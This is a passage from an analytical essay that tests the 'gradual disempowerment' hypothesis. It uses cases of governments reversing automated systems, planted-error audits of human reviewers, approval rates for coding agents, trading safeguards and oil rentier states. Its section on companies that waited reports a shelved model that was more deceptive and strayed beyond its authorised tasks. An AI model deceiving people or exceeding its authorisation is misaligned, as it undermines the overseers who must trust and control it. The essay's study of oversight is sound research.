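In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a model to score claims for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong. Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families* dates the model from 2013 and reports that the staff who handled the flagged files didn't understand the scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without anyone programming the change. Officials then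 demanded full repayment from parents over small errors, a practice that the country's highest administrative court accepted until 2019. The authority stopped using the model in 2020. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

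Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined data from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Privacy groups and others sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The government did not appeal. In 2024, though, parliament passed a broader law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud, which campaigners nicknamed "Super SyRI".

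Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it find people guilty of fraud with no employee involved. A state review of about 22,000 such findings later concluded that 93% were wrong. The agency had reportedly cut about a third of its staff when it introduced the software, yet within two years employees were deciding fraud cases again. The agency kept MiDAS for its other work.

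England's exam regulator used a statistical model to award A-level grades in August 2020, after the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams. The model lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. After four days of protest and threats of legal action, the government went back to the teachers' grades.

Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to select welfare applications for investigation more fairly than caseworkers did. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, an early version wrongly flagged migrants too often, so the city adjusted it. In a live trial in 2023, the adjusted version wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women too often instead. The city abandoned the system that November.

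| System | Launch to reversal | What forced the reversal | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | Test case and legal advice | Debts based on further evidence; later, pay data direct from employers |
| Dutch childcare model | About 7 years | Parents, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament | Compensation, and a planned subsidy paid directly to childcare providers |
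| SyRI | About 5½ years | Court ruling | A different data-sharing law |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Just under 2 years | Lawsuit and press coverage | Staff decisions, using the same software |
| England's exam model | 4 days | Protest and threats of legal action | Teachers' grades |
| Smart Check | About 7 months from the start of the trial | The city's own results | The caseworkers' existing checks |

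We can't tell from these times whether reversal gets harder, because the table includes only systems that were switched off. A faulty system that started in 2013 and is still running would be the best evidence for the ratchet, but it would never appear in such a list.

### The survey of cancelled systems

The largest collection of cases is *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University. It covers automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. In 2020 the researchers asked experts there for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. They found 61 systems, then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people. More than half of the 61 were in policing and law.

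Not all 61 cases are reversals. In 18, authorities banned or suspended a technology, usually facial recognition, possibly before anyone had used it. Public bodies dropped three more systems during development and nine after a trial. The remaining 31 systems were already in use.

Most cases had several causes, with an average of 2.4 per case. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society groups contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24, and legal action to 19. Concerns within government about privacy or bias contributed to 13, and critical official reviews to 12. In three cases, a company withdrew its product.

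Redden and colleagues don't claim to have found every cancellation, and nobody knows how many systems governments had in total. The 61 cancellations would be 20% of 300 systems or 2% of 3,000, and the 31 that were already in use would be 10% or 1%. The higher total seems easily possible. A single Danish benefits agency used 60 algorithms, according to Samaa TV, and 50 agencies like it would have 3,000.

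The relevant measure is the share of faulty systems that governments stopped. Even the true total of systems in use would be the wrong denominator, because governments ought to keep the ones that work. Stopping 31 would be a good record if 40 systems had serious faults (78%) but a poor one if 600 did (5%).

It can be hard to decide which systems are faulty. Fortune (2024) describes an Amnesty report on a Danish model that flags people who may have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. About 90% of the cases officials open because of the model turn out not to involve fraud. If random checks found fraud in 1% of cases, a model that was right 10% of the time would still spare many innocent people an investigation. Amnesty's objection that the model uses people's nationality would remain.

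### The ratchet as a testable claim

As a slogan, the ratchet can survive any number of reversals, because its defenders can say that the next one will be harder. A more precise version is that the yearly chance of reversal falls as an agency comes to depend on a system:

yearly chance of reversal = h × e^(−b × D)

D is the agency's dependence on the system, from 0 to 1. It could be the share of decisions the agency would be unable to make within three months of losing the system. The chance of reversal when there is no dependence is h, and b measures how strongly dependence lowers that chance. There is a ratchet only if b is well above zero. With h at 10% and b at 2, for example, an agency with no dependence on its system would have a 10% chance of reversing it in a given year, while an agency that depended on it completely would have a 1.4% chance.

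Using a system's age instead of D could make a ratchet appear where none exists, although it would be much easier. Suppose a country launches 100 systems. Half are bad, and each year the government cancels 20% of those that remain. The other half are good, and it cancels 2% of those a year. In the first year, it cancels 11 of the 100. After ten years, only about 5 bad systems and 41 good ones are left, and the yearly cancellation rate has dropped to about 4%. Old systems now look firmly entrenched because most of the bad ones are gone, even though no individual system has become harder to cancel.

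Researchers can avoid this by comparing only systems in which a court, auditor or other independent body has found a serious fault, and by measuring dependence before the fault became known.

### What a register would need

Redden and colleagues recommend that all levels of government keep public registers of their systems. Some cities, including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York, already had one when they wrote. To test the ratchet, each entry would need:

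- the launch date, recorded before the launch, and any dates on which the agency paused, changed or ended the system;
- how many decisions it makes, and how many of those a person actually changes;
- how many employees could still do the work, with the results of a regular exercise in which they do it for a week without the system;
- every serious fault that an independent body finds, with the date;
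- what replaced the system, including any later system that does a similar job.

The audit body that the Royal Commission proposed could supply the list of faults. The register would also have to be fairly large. Suppose the yearly chance of reversal is 4% for faulty systems with low dependence and 2% for those with high dependence. With 250 systems in each group, followed for four years, we would expect about 40 reversals in the low-dependence group and 20 in the high-dependence group. Chance would typically shift that gap by about 8, so the difference would be reasonably clear. With 50 systems in each group, we would expect 8 and 4 reversals, a gap too small to show much.

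Registering systems before launch guards against survivorship bias. A register started in 2026 that listed only the systems then running would omit every system that had already failed, making older systems look more durable than they were.

Redden and colleagues searched news reports and asked experts, so they were more likely to find cancellations that had caused a scandal. Their record would miss a system that an agency quietly retired when the contract expired, which makes reversal look rarer than it is. It also omits faulty systems that nobody has noticed, which makes governments look better at catching mistakes than they are.

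The register also needs to record what happens to systems for years after a reversal. When the department paused Robodebt in January 2017, the pause would have looked like a success for the scheme's critics. Bans can also be temporary. New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in 2020 and lifted part of the ban in 2022, and Virginia did much the same between 2021 and 2022.

### How much the reversals count for

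Robodebt is better evidence against gradual disempowerment than it first appears, because the people who won had little economic leverage. Implicit alignment should protect people on benefits less than almost anyone, since they supply little work or tax, and many of those in the Robodebt case were poor or ill. They still used explicit means, mainly the courts, to force the government to cancel its claims, refund the money and pay compensation twice.

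A proponent could answer that lawyers, judges and journalists did much to force governments to switch these systems off, and that governments still need all of them. Elections did less. Australian voters re-elected the government in May 2019 while Robodebt was running, though the change of government three years later led to the inquiry. If AI replaced most court staff, lawyers and reporters, the next group of wrongly accused people might have nobody to help them. The existing cases can't test this, because none comes from a country where that has happened.

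The systems were also unusually easy to challenge. A tribunal member could refute a debt calculated from averaged income with a few payslips. The Dutch childcare scores were harder to challenge because even the staff couldn't explain them, and that model took longer to stop. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but errors will probably be harder to prove in a system that gives different reasons for each of a million decisions.

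An even bigger limitation is that governments could do without most of this work. If a department stops looking for old overpayments, it loses some money, but pensions still arrive. Police can stop trying to predict burglaries and carry on patrolling. But a government can't stop assessing taxes or paying benefits for a year while it trains new staff. Michigan's MiDAS did both kinds of work, and the agency stopped using it for fraud findings but kept using it to run unemployment insurance. The ratchet is most plausible for work that can't stop, and the cases people usually cite against it include very little work of that kind.

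Some systems also came back in another form, but this doesn't always support the ratchet. Since late 2020, Australia has used pay information that employers send to the tax office each payday to help people on benefits report their income. This is more automated than averaging but far more accurate, so it is less likely to produce the false debts that people had objected to. A test should therefore count a proven repair as a success for human influence, even if a machine still does the work. If a government instead renamed a system and kept the fault that a court had condemned, that would be evidence of a ratchet.

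For now, reversals should change our belief in gradual disempowerment very little. The ratchet would make them rarer over time without ruling them out, and most governments are at an early stage of dependence. If we assign the present record a probability of 0.9 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.97 under its rival, belief in gradual disempowerment falls only from 0.30 to about 0.28.

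### Rollbacks and expansions with newer AI

Governments have withdrawn some newer AI systems, but mostly before they made any decisions. In January 2025 *The Guardian* reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for businesses, and reporters found that it advised businesses to break the law. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down. Press coverage and an election again led to the decision, but the chatbot only gave advice, and the city could easily do without it.

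Governments have also expanded their use of AI in more ambitious ways. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister, with responsibility for public procurement, though it is unclear how much Diella decides. In January 2026 Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began a six-year trial in six states in which companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary. A clinician must make any decision to refuse, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

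Older scoring systems are also still expanding or being challenged. Amnesty International USA reports that in October 2024 it and 14 other groups asked France's highest administrative court to stop the national family benefits agency from scoring claimants by risk.

It is hard to find clear cases of a government taking decisions back from a modern language model after relying on it for years. This isn't yet evidence for the ratchet, since hardly any government has relied on one for that long. The Medicare trial should be a useful early case. If independent checks found many wrongful refusals, the government could end it fairly easily in 2027. Ending it might be harder by 2031, when hospitals, insurers and the agency's own staff might have organised their work around it.

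### A pattern that would count against the ratchet

Suppose registers in several countries listed at least 300 systems in which an independent body had found a serious fault between 2028 and 2031. Researchers would divide them into three equal groups by how much the agency had depended on the system beforehand, then follow each one until 2036. The ratchet would be in serious trouble if:

- agencies had stopped or repaired at least two-thirds of the most dependent group within two years;
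- this share was no more than ten percentage points below the share in the least dependent group;
- results were about as good for modern AI systems, and for work that can't stop, such as paying pensions;
- independent checks three years later found that the fault had not returned.

With 100 systems in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups by about seven percentage points, so researchers would notice a large effect of dependence but could miss a small one. Finding 300 serious faults would also require far more auditing than most governments do now.

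If this pattern has a probability of 0.2 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.5 under the ordinary-technology hypothesis, seeing it would lower belief in gradual disempowerment from 0.30 to about 0.15. If the registers existed and the pattern didn't appear, belief would rise to about 0.41. It should rise further if agencies admitted their systems were faulty but kept running them because they no longer had anyone who could do the work.

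Even without good registers, a few well-documented cases could be useful evidence. For example, a tax office might rely on AI for eight years, lose in court over how it assessed people, and within two years move the work to its staff or to a corrected system while continuing to collect taxes. That would be much stronger evidence against the ratchet than another case like Robodebt.

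## Whether competition removes human oversight inside companies

Businesses are a good place to look first for evidence of whether AI erodes human oversight because, unlike a tax office, they can lose customers to rivals that check their work less carefully. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can't compete at all.

Companies are already moving people from doing work to checking it. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied how more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. Doctors now edit a model's draft replies to patients, and lawyers review clauses a model has found. Armstrong and Shah compare this to the machinist who once operated a mill by hand and now watches a computer run it. The competition claim is about how many of the AI's mistakes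 these supervisors catch, which Armstrong and Shah did not measure.

### Turning the claim into a test

If competition removes human oversight inside companies, oversight should fall faster where competition is stronger, and firms that keep it should lose business to firms that don't. "Oversight" here has to mean human review that detects and changes wrong decisions. Formal approval alone can survive almost any amount of competition because clicking a button takes so little effort.

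A simple test of the first part would be:

change in effective oversight = g + b × competition + c × change in AI accuracy + e

Effective oversight is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that staff catch and correct. Competition could be measured as the share of customers who switch supplier in a year. The competition claim predicts that competition has a clear negative effect on oversight, after allowing for changes common to all firms and the effect of better AI.

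The accuracy term matters because a company has good reason to check less when there are fewer mistakes to find. Say an AI that handles refunds gets 10% of them wrong and staff catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of customers receive a wrong decision. A few years later, it gets 2% wrong and staff catch only 20% of the mistakes. Effective oversight has fallen by two-thirds, but only 1.6% of customers now receive a wrong decision. Both hypotheses allow for that, so a fall in oversight supports the competition claim only if it is larger than the improvement in accuracy would justify.

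Industries with strong competition differ from others in many ways. Software companies, for example, compete hard but also employ people who enjoy trying new tools. A more convincing test would compare branches of one company that face different numbers of local rivals, or the same branch before and after a rival opens nearby.

### Planting errors among the machine's decisions

Many companies could easily count how often staff override an AI, but a falling count could mean either that the AI has improved or that staff have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends planting known errors, or "canaries", in the AI's output to see whether reviewers notice them.

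Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a month and staff review all of them. To test the review, the insurer adds 200 claims with decisions it knows are wrong, and intercepts them before they can affect anyone. Staff catch 120 of the 200, or 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. In the same month, staff correct 300 of the AI's real mistakes. If they catch real mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, the AI made about 500 (300 / 0.6), and about 200 got through.

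Five years later, staff correct only 100 real mistakes a month. If they still catch 60% of the planted errors, the AI now makes about 167 mistakes a month and 67 get through, so the AI has improved a great deal. If they catch 20%, the AI still makes about 500 and 400 get through, even though the override count is the same.

The insurer also has to track how often staff reject correct decisions, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It should count an error as caught only if the decision changes. A commenter on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that oversight can fail after a reviewer spots the problem, for example because the organisation responds slowly or fears liability.

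Airports have used a version of this method for decades. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells the screener whether they found the weapon.

Experiments with planted errors show that people often follow bad advice from a machine. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using advice from what they believed was an AI. The least experienced chose the right category 80% of the time when the advice was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. In a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) found that those who received a better AI assessed job applications less accurately than those who received a worse one, because they put in less effort.

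But people don't always defer. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a technical fault produced wrong risk scores for some calls to an American child-welfare hotline, staff overrode those scores more often than the correct ones. The staff could check the scores against the family's records, whereas the radiologists had only the image and their own judgement.

If planted errors are more common than real ones, they can make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target object, and found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one but 30% when only 1% did. An insurer whose AI is wrong once in 1,000 claims would need 200,000 claims to plant 200 errors at that rate. Planting them more often requires fewer claims, but it keeps reviewers more alert than usual. Researchers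 can at least keep the rate and difficulty of planted errors the same at every company and in every year, so that the comparison is fair even if the measured detection rates are too high.

Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. If a bonus depended on catching planted errors, staff would learn what planted errors look like.

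### Fewer readings and more cancers found

A measure that only counted human checks would get some cases badly wrong. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read the riskiest. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with the AI.

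Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

These radiologists may well have followed some wrong advice, as those in Dratsch's study did, but the new arrangement still did better overall. Human readings fell by nearly half and women were diagnosed earlier, so it would be strange to call the change disempowerment. The trial is therefore a useful control case for proposed measures of lost oversight, and any measure that would have flagged it is flawed.

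The trial does not show that people can leave the process. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the hospitals could have gone back to two readers per mammogram. The researchers could also check the results without relying on the AI, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent eventually. If radiologists gradually lost the ability to find cancers that the AI had missed, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests might happen, planted errors could reveal the loss before patients were harmed.

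### What happened to approval of coding agents

Programmers have gone further than doctors in handing over decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for newer users.

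Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval probably has longer turns, which gives users more time to interrupt each one. Also, not all interruptions are oversight. Users made 17% of them because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help.

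Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people review agents' permission requests less carefully out of habit. One participant paid less attention to the requests as they became familiar, though another had become more careful after reading horror stories about agents. Time pressure reduced attention further, so competition could weaken oversight without any manager deciding to reduce it.

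A test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that human approval had become a weak safeguard. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

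In the published results, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone. So in this test, asking a person to approve every command added about half a percentage point of protection.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Still, a gap this large probably wouldn't disappear. In August 2026, the company began making the automated check the default for many customers. Among business customers, those who use it submit about 25% more code changes, though keener or more productive programmers may have adopted it first.

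Human approval of individual commands was already mostly a formality, and replacing it seems to have reduced harm. The change superficially resembles what Kulveit and colleagues predicted, because a company that insisted on human approval of every command might produce less than its rivals and be only slightly safer. But people were much more critical of larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a bad one, so a useful next experiment would plant dangerous plans instead of dangerous commands. If programmers reliably caught those, they would have kept the more important form of control while giving up a tedious one.

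Mitchell and colleagues are less optimistic because they think using AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it. They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan that the person has to keep in mind. The rise in interruptions is mild evidence for the objection, and the fall in refusals over a session supports the reply. Neither shows how ten years of supervising agents affects people.

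### Companies that reversed or waited

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further than most in replacing customer service staff. It claimed that a chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time employees (Fortune, 2024). In May 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality" (The Star, *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025).

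Klarna only partly reversed course. By November 2025, it said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but the number of active users had grown by 32%, so spending per user had fallen by about 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski expects the whole workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 as people leave.

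Klarna is a better example of replacement than of oversight, since nobody has published how often its staff correct the chatbot's decisions. It does show that competition can give a company reason to bring people back when customers notice bad service and can go elsewhere, though this may not last. If the chatbot becomes good enough that few customers ask for a person, competition will no longer give Klarna reason to keep those jobs, and there may be nobody left there who can tell when the chatbot treats a customer wrongly.

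Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers also have wide discretion over how they use AI. Many of the companies they studied were long-established industry leaders that experimented quickly because they feared disruption by newcomers. One insurer ordered an internal AI platform in April 2023 and wanted it ready by 1 May. But when its staff proposed more than 300 uses that year, it selected only about 30, after a committee had considered the financial effects, the regulations and the company's own principles. Competition also didn't push all the companies to use AI in the same way. Some used it to reduce the skill a task required, while others needed as much expertise as before or more. This counts a little against the claim that competition quickly removes human oversight, although large incumbents can stay careful for longer than most firms.

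OpenAI also chose to wait, despite working in one of the world's most competitive industries. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

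People inside OpenAI found a problem and stopped the release, so oversight worked. But the company may have lost little by stopping it, since it had another model out by November and a model that strays outside its authorised tasks is also a worse product. Oversight would face a harder test if customers loved a model that failed an evaluation they didn't care about. The decision also came in a month when public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026), so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as its users.

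### Automated trading after two failures

Trading firms stopped requiring a person to approve each order long before language models existed, because a firm that waited for approval would lose nearly every trade to faster competitors. If competition removes human control anywhere, it should have done so in trading.

On 6 May 2010 an investment company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts that track the value of the stock market. According to a joint report by American regulators that September, the program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, without regard to price. Other automated traders began passing the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Major share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes. Then a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied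 and began to recover.

In June 2010, regulators started requiring trading pauses in individual stocks, and in 2013 they replaced the pauses with price bands outside which a stock can't trade. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also adopted a rule that makes brokers check orders automatically against set limits before sending them to the market.

That rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest American traders, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server sent out millions of unintended orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was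 working, which made the problem worse. Knight needed a rescue within days, and a rival took it over the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule on limits, and in 2014 set stricter testing requirements for exchanges and other central trading systems.

Knight had people overseeing its trading, but they couldn't react fast enough to help. Competition punished the firm for its weak controls, contrary to the simple claim that competition removes human oversight. One near-bankruptcy is limited evidence, though, because firms that took similar risks and got away with them don't appear in any SEC order.

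The trading industry as a whole is better evidence. People stopped approving individual trades but kept control of the rules under which machines trade, and those rules have survived more than a decade of intense competition. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect of automatic cut-offs and limits. Keeping control was easier in trading because failures are obvious within minutes and the firms that lose money are rich enough to complain effectively. Neither is true for most people who receive a wrong decision from a company's software.

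### Health insurers and the 1.2-second review

In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to pick out treatments that didn't match an approved list of diagnoses, and that doctors employed by Cigna then signed refusals of those claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 payments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that the patients had already received their treatment.

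A doctor had formally reviewed each of those refusals, but probably couldn't have detected a wrong one in 1.2 seconds. Planting errors among the cases would have shown within days whether reviewers could catch them.

The usual commercial reason to control software is weak here. Wrongly refusing a claim saves the insurer money unless the patient appeals, and ProPublica found that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to do so. Many Americans get insurance through an employer and can't easily switch if they are unhappy. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim fits this case well, because the system already rewarded outcomes that were bad for people and automation made it easier to pursue them. But that mechanism is different from the competition claim, and more competition for patients might have improved the reviews.

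Several states have since required human review by law. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional, not AI alone, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent judgement. Cigna's doctors would have met a rule that required only a signature, so the requirement for independent judgement matters, provided that somebody checks whether doctors follow it.

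### Does regulation refute the claim or delay it?

Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their remedies. They also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. They warn that companies may hand authority to AI whatever the letter or spirit of the law. Oversight that survives only because a law requires it could be evidence against the claim that such laws won't hold, but not against the claim that competition removes oversight by default.

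Trading limits have held partly because they apply to every firm in the market, so no firm gains an advantage over a domestic rival by being less careful. They also disrupt little, since a stock might pause for five minutes a few times a year. Having a doctor spend ten minutes on every refusal is a large and permanent expense, so trading limits are weaker evidence that this kind of oversight would last.

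Health insurance would make a better test because American law already creates a comparison group. Federal law exempts employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves from most state insurance rules, and the same insurers often process claims for both these plans and state-regulated ones. Researchers could plant wrong refusals in both. Suppose that in 2028 reviewers catch 70% of them where a state law requires a doctor's review and 40% where it doesn't apply. If the gap is still about 30 points in 2036, the law has protected effective oversight for eight years despite a constant incentive to weaken it. If the gap has shrunk to 5 points because the regulated reviews got worse, while doctors still sign every refusal, the companies are following the law's wording without providing the oversight it was meant to secure.

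We can also look for growing pressure on rules that are still in force. If regulation only delays the effect, the cost advantage of exempt firms should grow as AI improves, and regulated firms should lobby harder for exemptions or move work to places without the rule. A law would be more than a delay if it lasted while its cost to firms stayed flat or fell. If that cost doubled every few years, the law might be close to failing even though it was still in force.

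### The result that would count against the claim

To learn what happens by default, researchers need to study industries where no law requires human review. Suppose they use planted errors to measure effective oversight from 2028 to 2036 at 80 branches of many companies, 40 of them in strongly competitive local markets. If the change in oversight typically varies by 15 percentage points from branch to branch, chance alone would shift the difference between the two groups' average changes by about 3.4 points (15 × √(2/40)). A difference of ten points would therefore be fairly clear.

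The competition claim would be in serious trouble if:

- after allowing for accuracy, effective oversight fell by no more than five points further in the more competitive markets;
- companies in the top third for effective oversight kept their share of sales against companies in the bottom third;
- this held even where dropping human review had cut a rival's costs by at least 10%.

Without the last condition, a proponent could reply that AI wasn't yet good enough for oversight to be a handicap. That reply would fail if careless rivals were already saving 10% and careful firms still kept their customers.

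Suppose this result has a probability of 0.3 under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and 0.65 under the ordinary-technology hypothesis. Seeing it would then lower belief in gradual disempowerment from 0.30 to about 0.17, while a study that did not find it would raise belief to about 0.46. The drop is limited because, as Douglas says, competition is only one of the ways people could lose influence. Companies might keep excellent human oversight and use it to serve their owners at everyone else's expense.

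## Oil states as a test of whether governments neglect people they do not need

If companies come to serve only their owners, people would normally turn to their government. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that this will work less and less well, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work for revenue has less reason to listen to them. No government depends on AI revenue yet, but dozens have depended on oil revenue, so researchers can test this mechanism using their history.

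Oil money seems to have helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies, which is closer to what the hypothesis predicts for AI.

### Rentier states and the intelligence curse

In economics, a rent is income above what it costs to produce something. A barrel of oil that costs $10 to extract and sells for $70 yields a rent of $60. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy used "rentier state" for a country whose government receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the term in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. In his definition, foreigners pay the rent directly to the government. Only a few people help to produce it, and everyone else only distributes or spends it.

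Luciani argued that such a government can tax people lightly or not at all, which gives them less reason to demand a say. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, lists other ways oil could protect an autocrat. The government can buy support with jobs and benefits, crowd out independent groups, or pay for a bigger army. Oil can also make a country rich without the social changes, such as wider education, that usually increase pressure for democracy.

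The tax argument comes from European history, where kings who needed money had to bargain with parliaments, and it may not apply everywhere. The political scientist John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though it had led to revolts.

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects a further problem if people come to live on a state basic income. Their only way to get richer would be to campaign for a larger payment, so politics would become a permanent fight over payments, and governments would have a reason to keep citizens away from power.

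Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of the problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists blame for poor growth and bad government in oil-rich countries. They argue that AI is more like oil than the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital and the few organisations that control it can profit without many workers. Governments and companies would then stop investing in schools, wages and welfare, because those investments would no longer pay off.

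Drago and Laine also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on company profits, which anyone could check. These taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a rise towards the oil states' figures as a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is a democracy and Saudi Arabia is not, so the source of a government's revenue can't by itself show whether people have lost influence.

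### Comparing countries with one another

Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He predicted each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, using its score five years earlier, its income, its Muslim share of the population, its OECD membership, and its exports of oil and other minerals relative to GDP. Depending on oil as much as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's predicted score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops did not lower it. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them, not to the government.

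The tax explanation did less well. When Ross controlled for the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%. Most of the effect therefore seems to work through something other than taxes, if oil causes it at all.

A bigger problem, which appears in one of Ross's footnotes, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he allowed each country its own permanent level of democracy. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938, so oil can't be the original reason it isn't a democracy.

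### Following countries over time

To address that problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back to 1800 and checked whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Andersen and Ross (2014), who reanalysed the data in *The Big Oil Change*, report that Haber and Menaldo found this pattern in only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical models covering 163 countries also showed no general harm to democracy.

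An invented example shows why the two approaches can disagree. The numbers are average democracy scores out of 100.

| | 1975 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil states | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Similar states without oil | 40 | 70 | +30 |

Between 1975 and 2005, the oil states rose 10 points while the comparison group rose 30. This suggests that oil reduced the oil states' gain by 20 points, provided the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The 40-point gap in 2005 is a less reliable measure of oil's effect, because half of it already existed in 1975 and may have nothing to do with oil. Looking only at the oil states' 10-point rise could make oil seem harmless.

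Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country analysis wrongly follows only the oil states. Those states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil improved much more.

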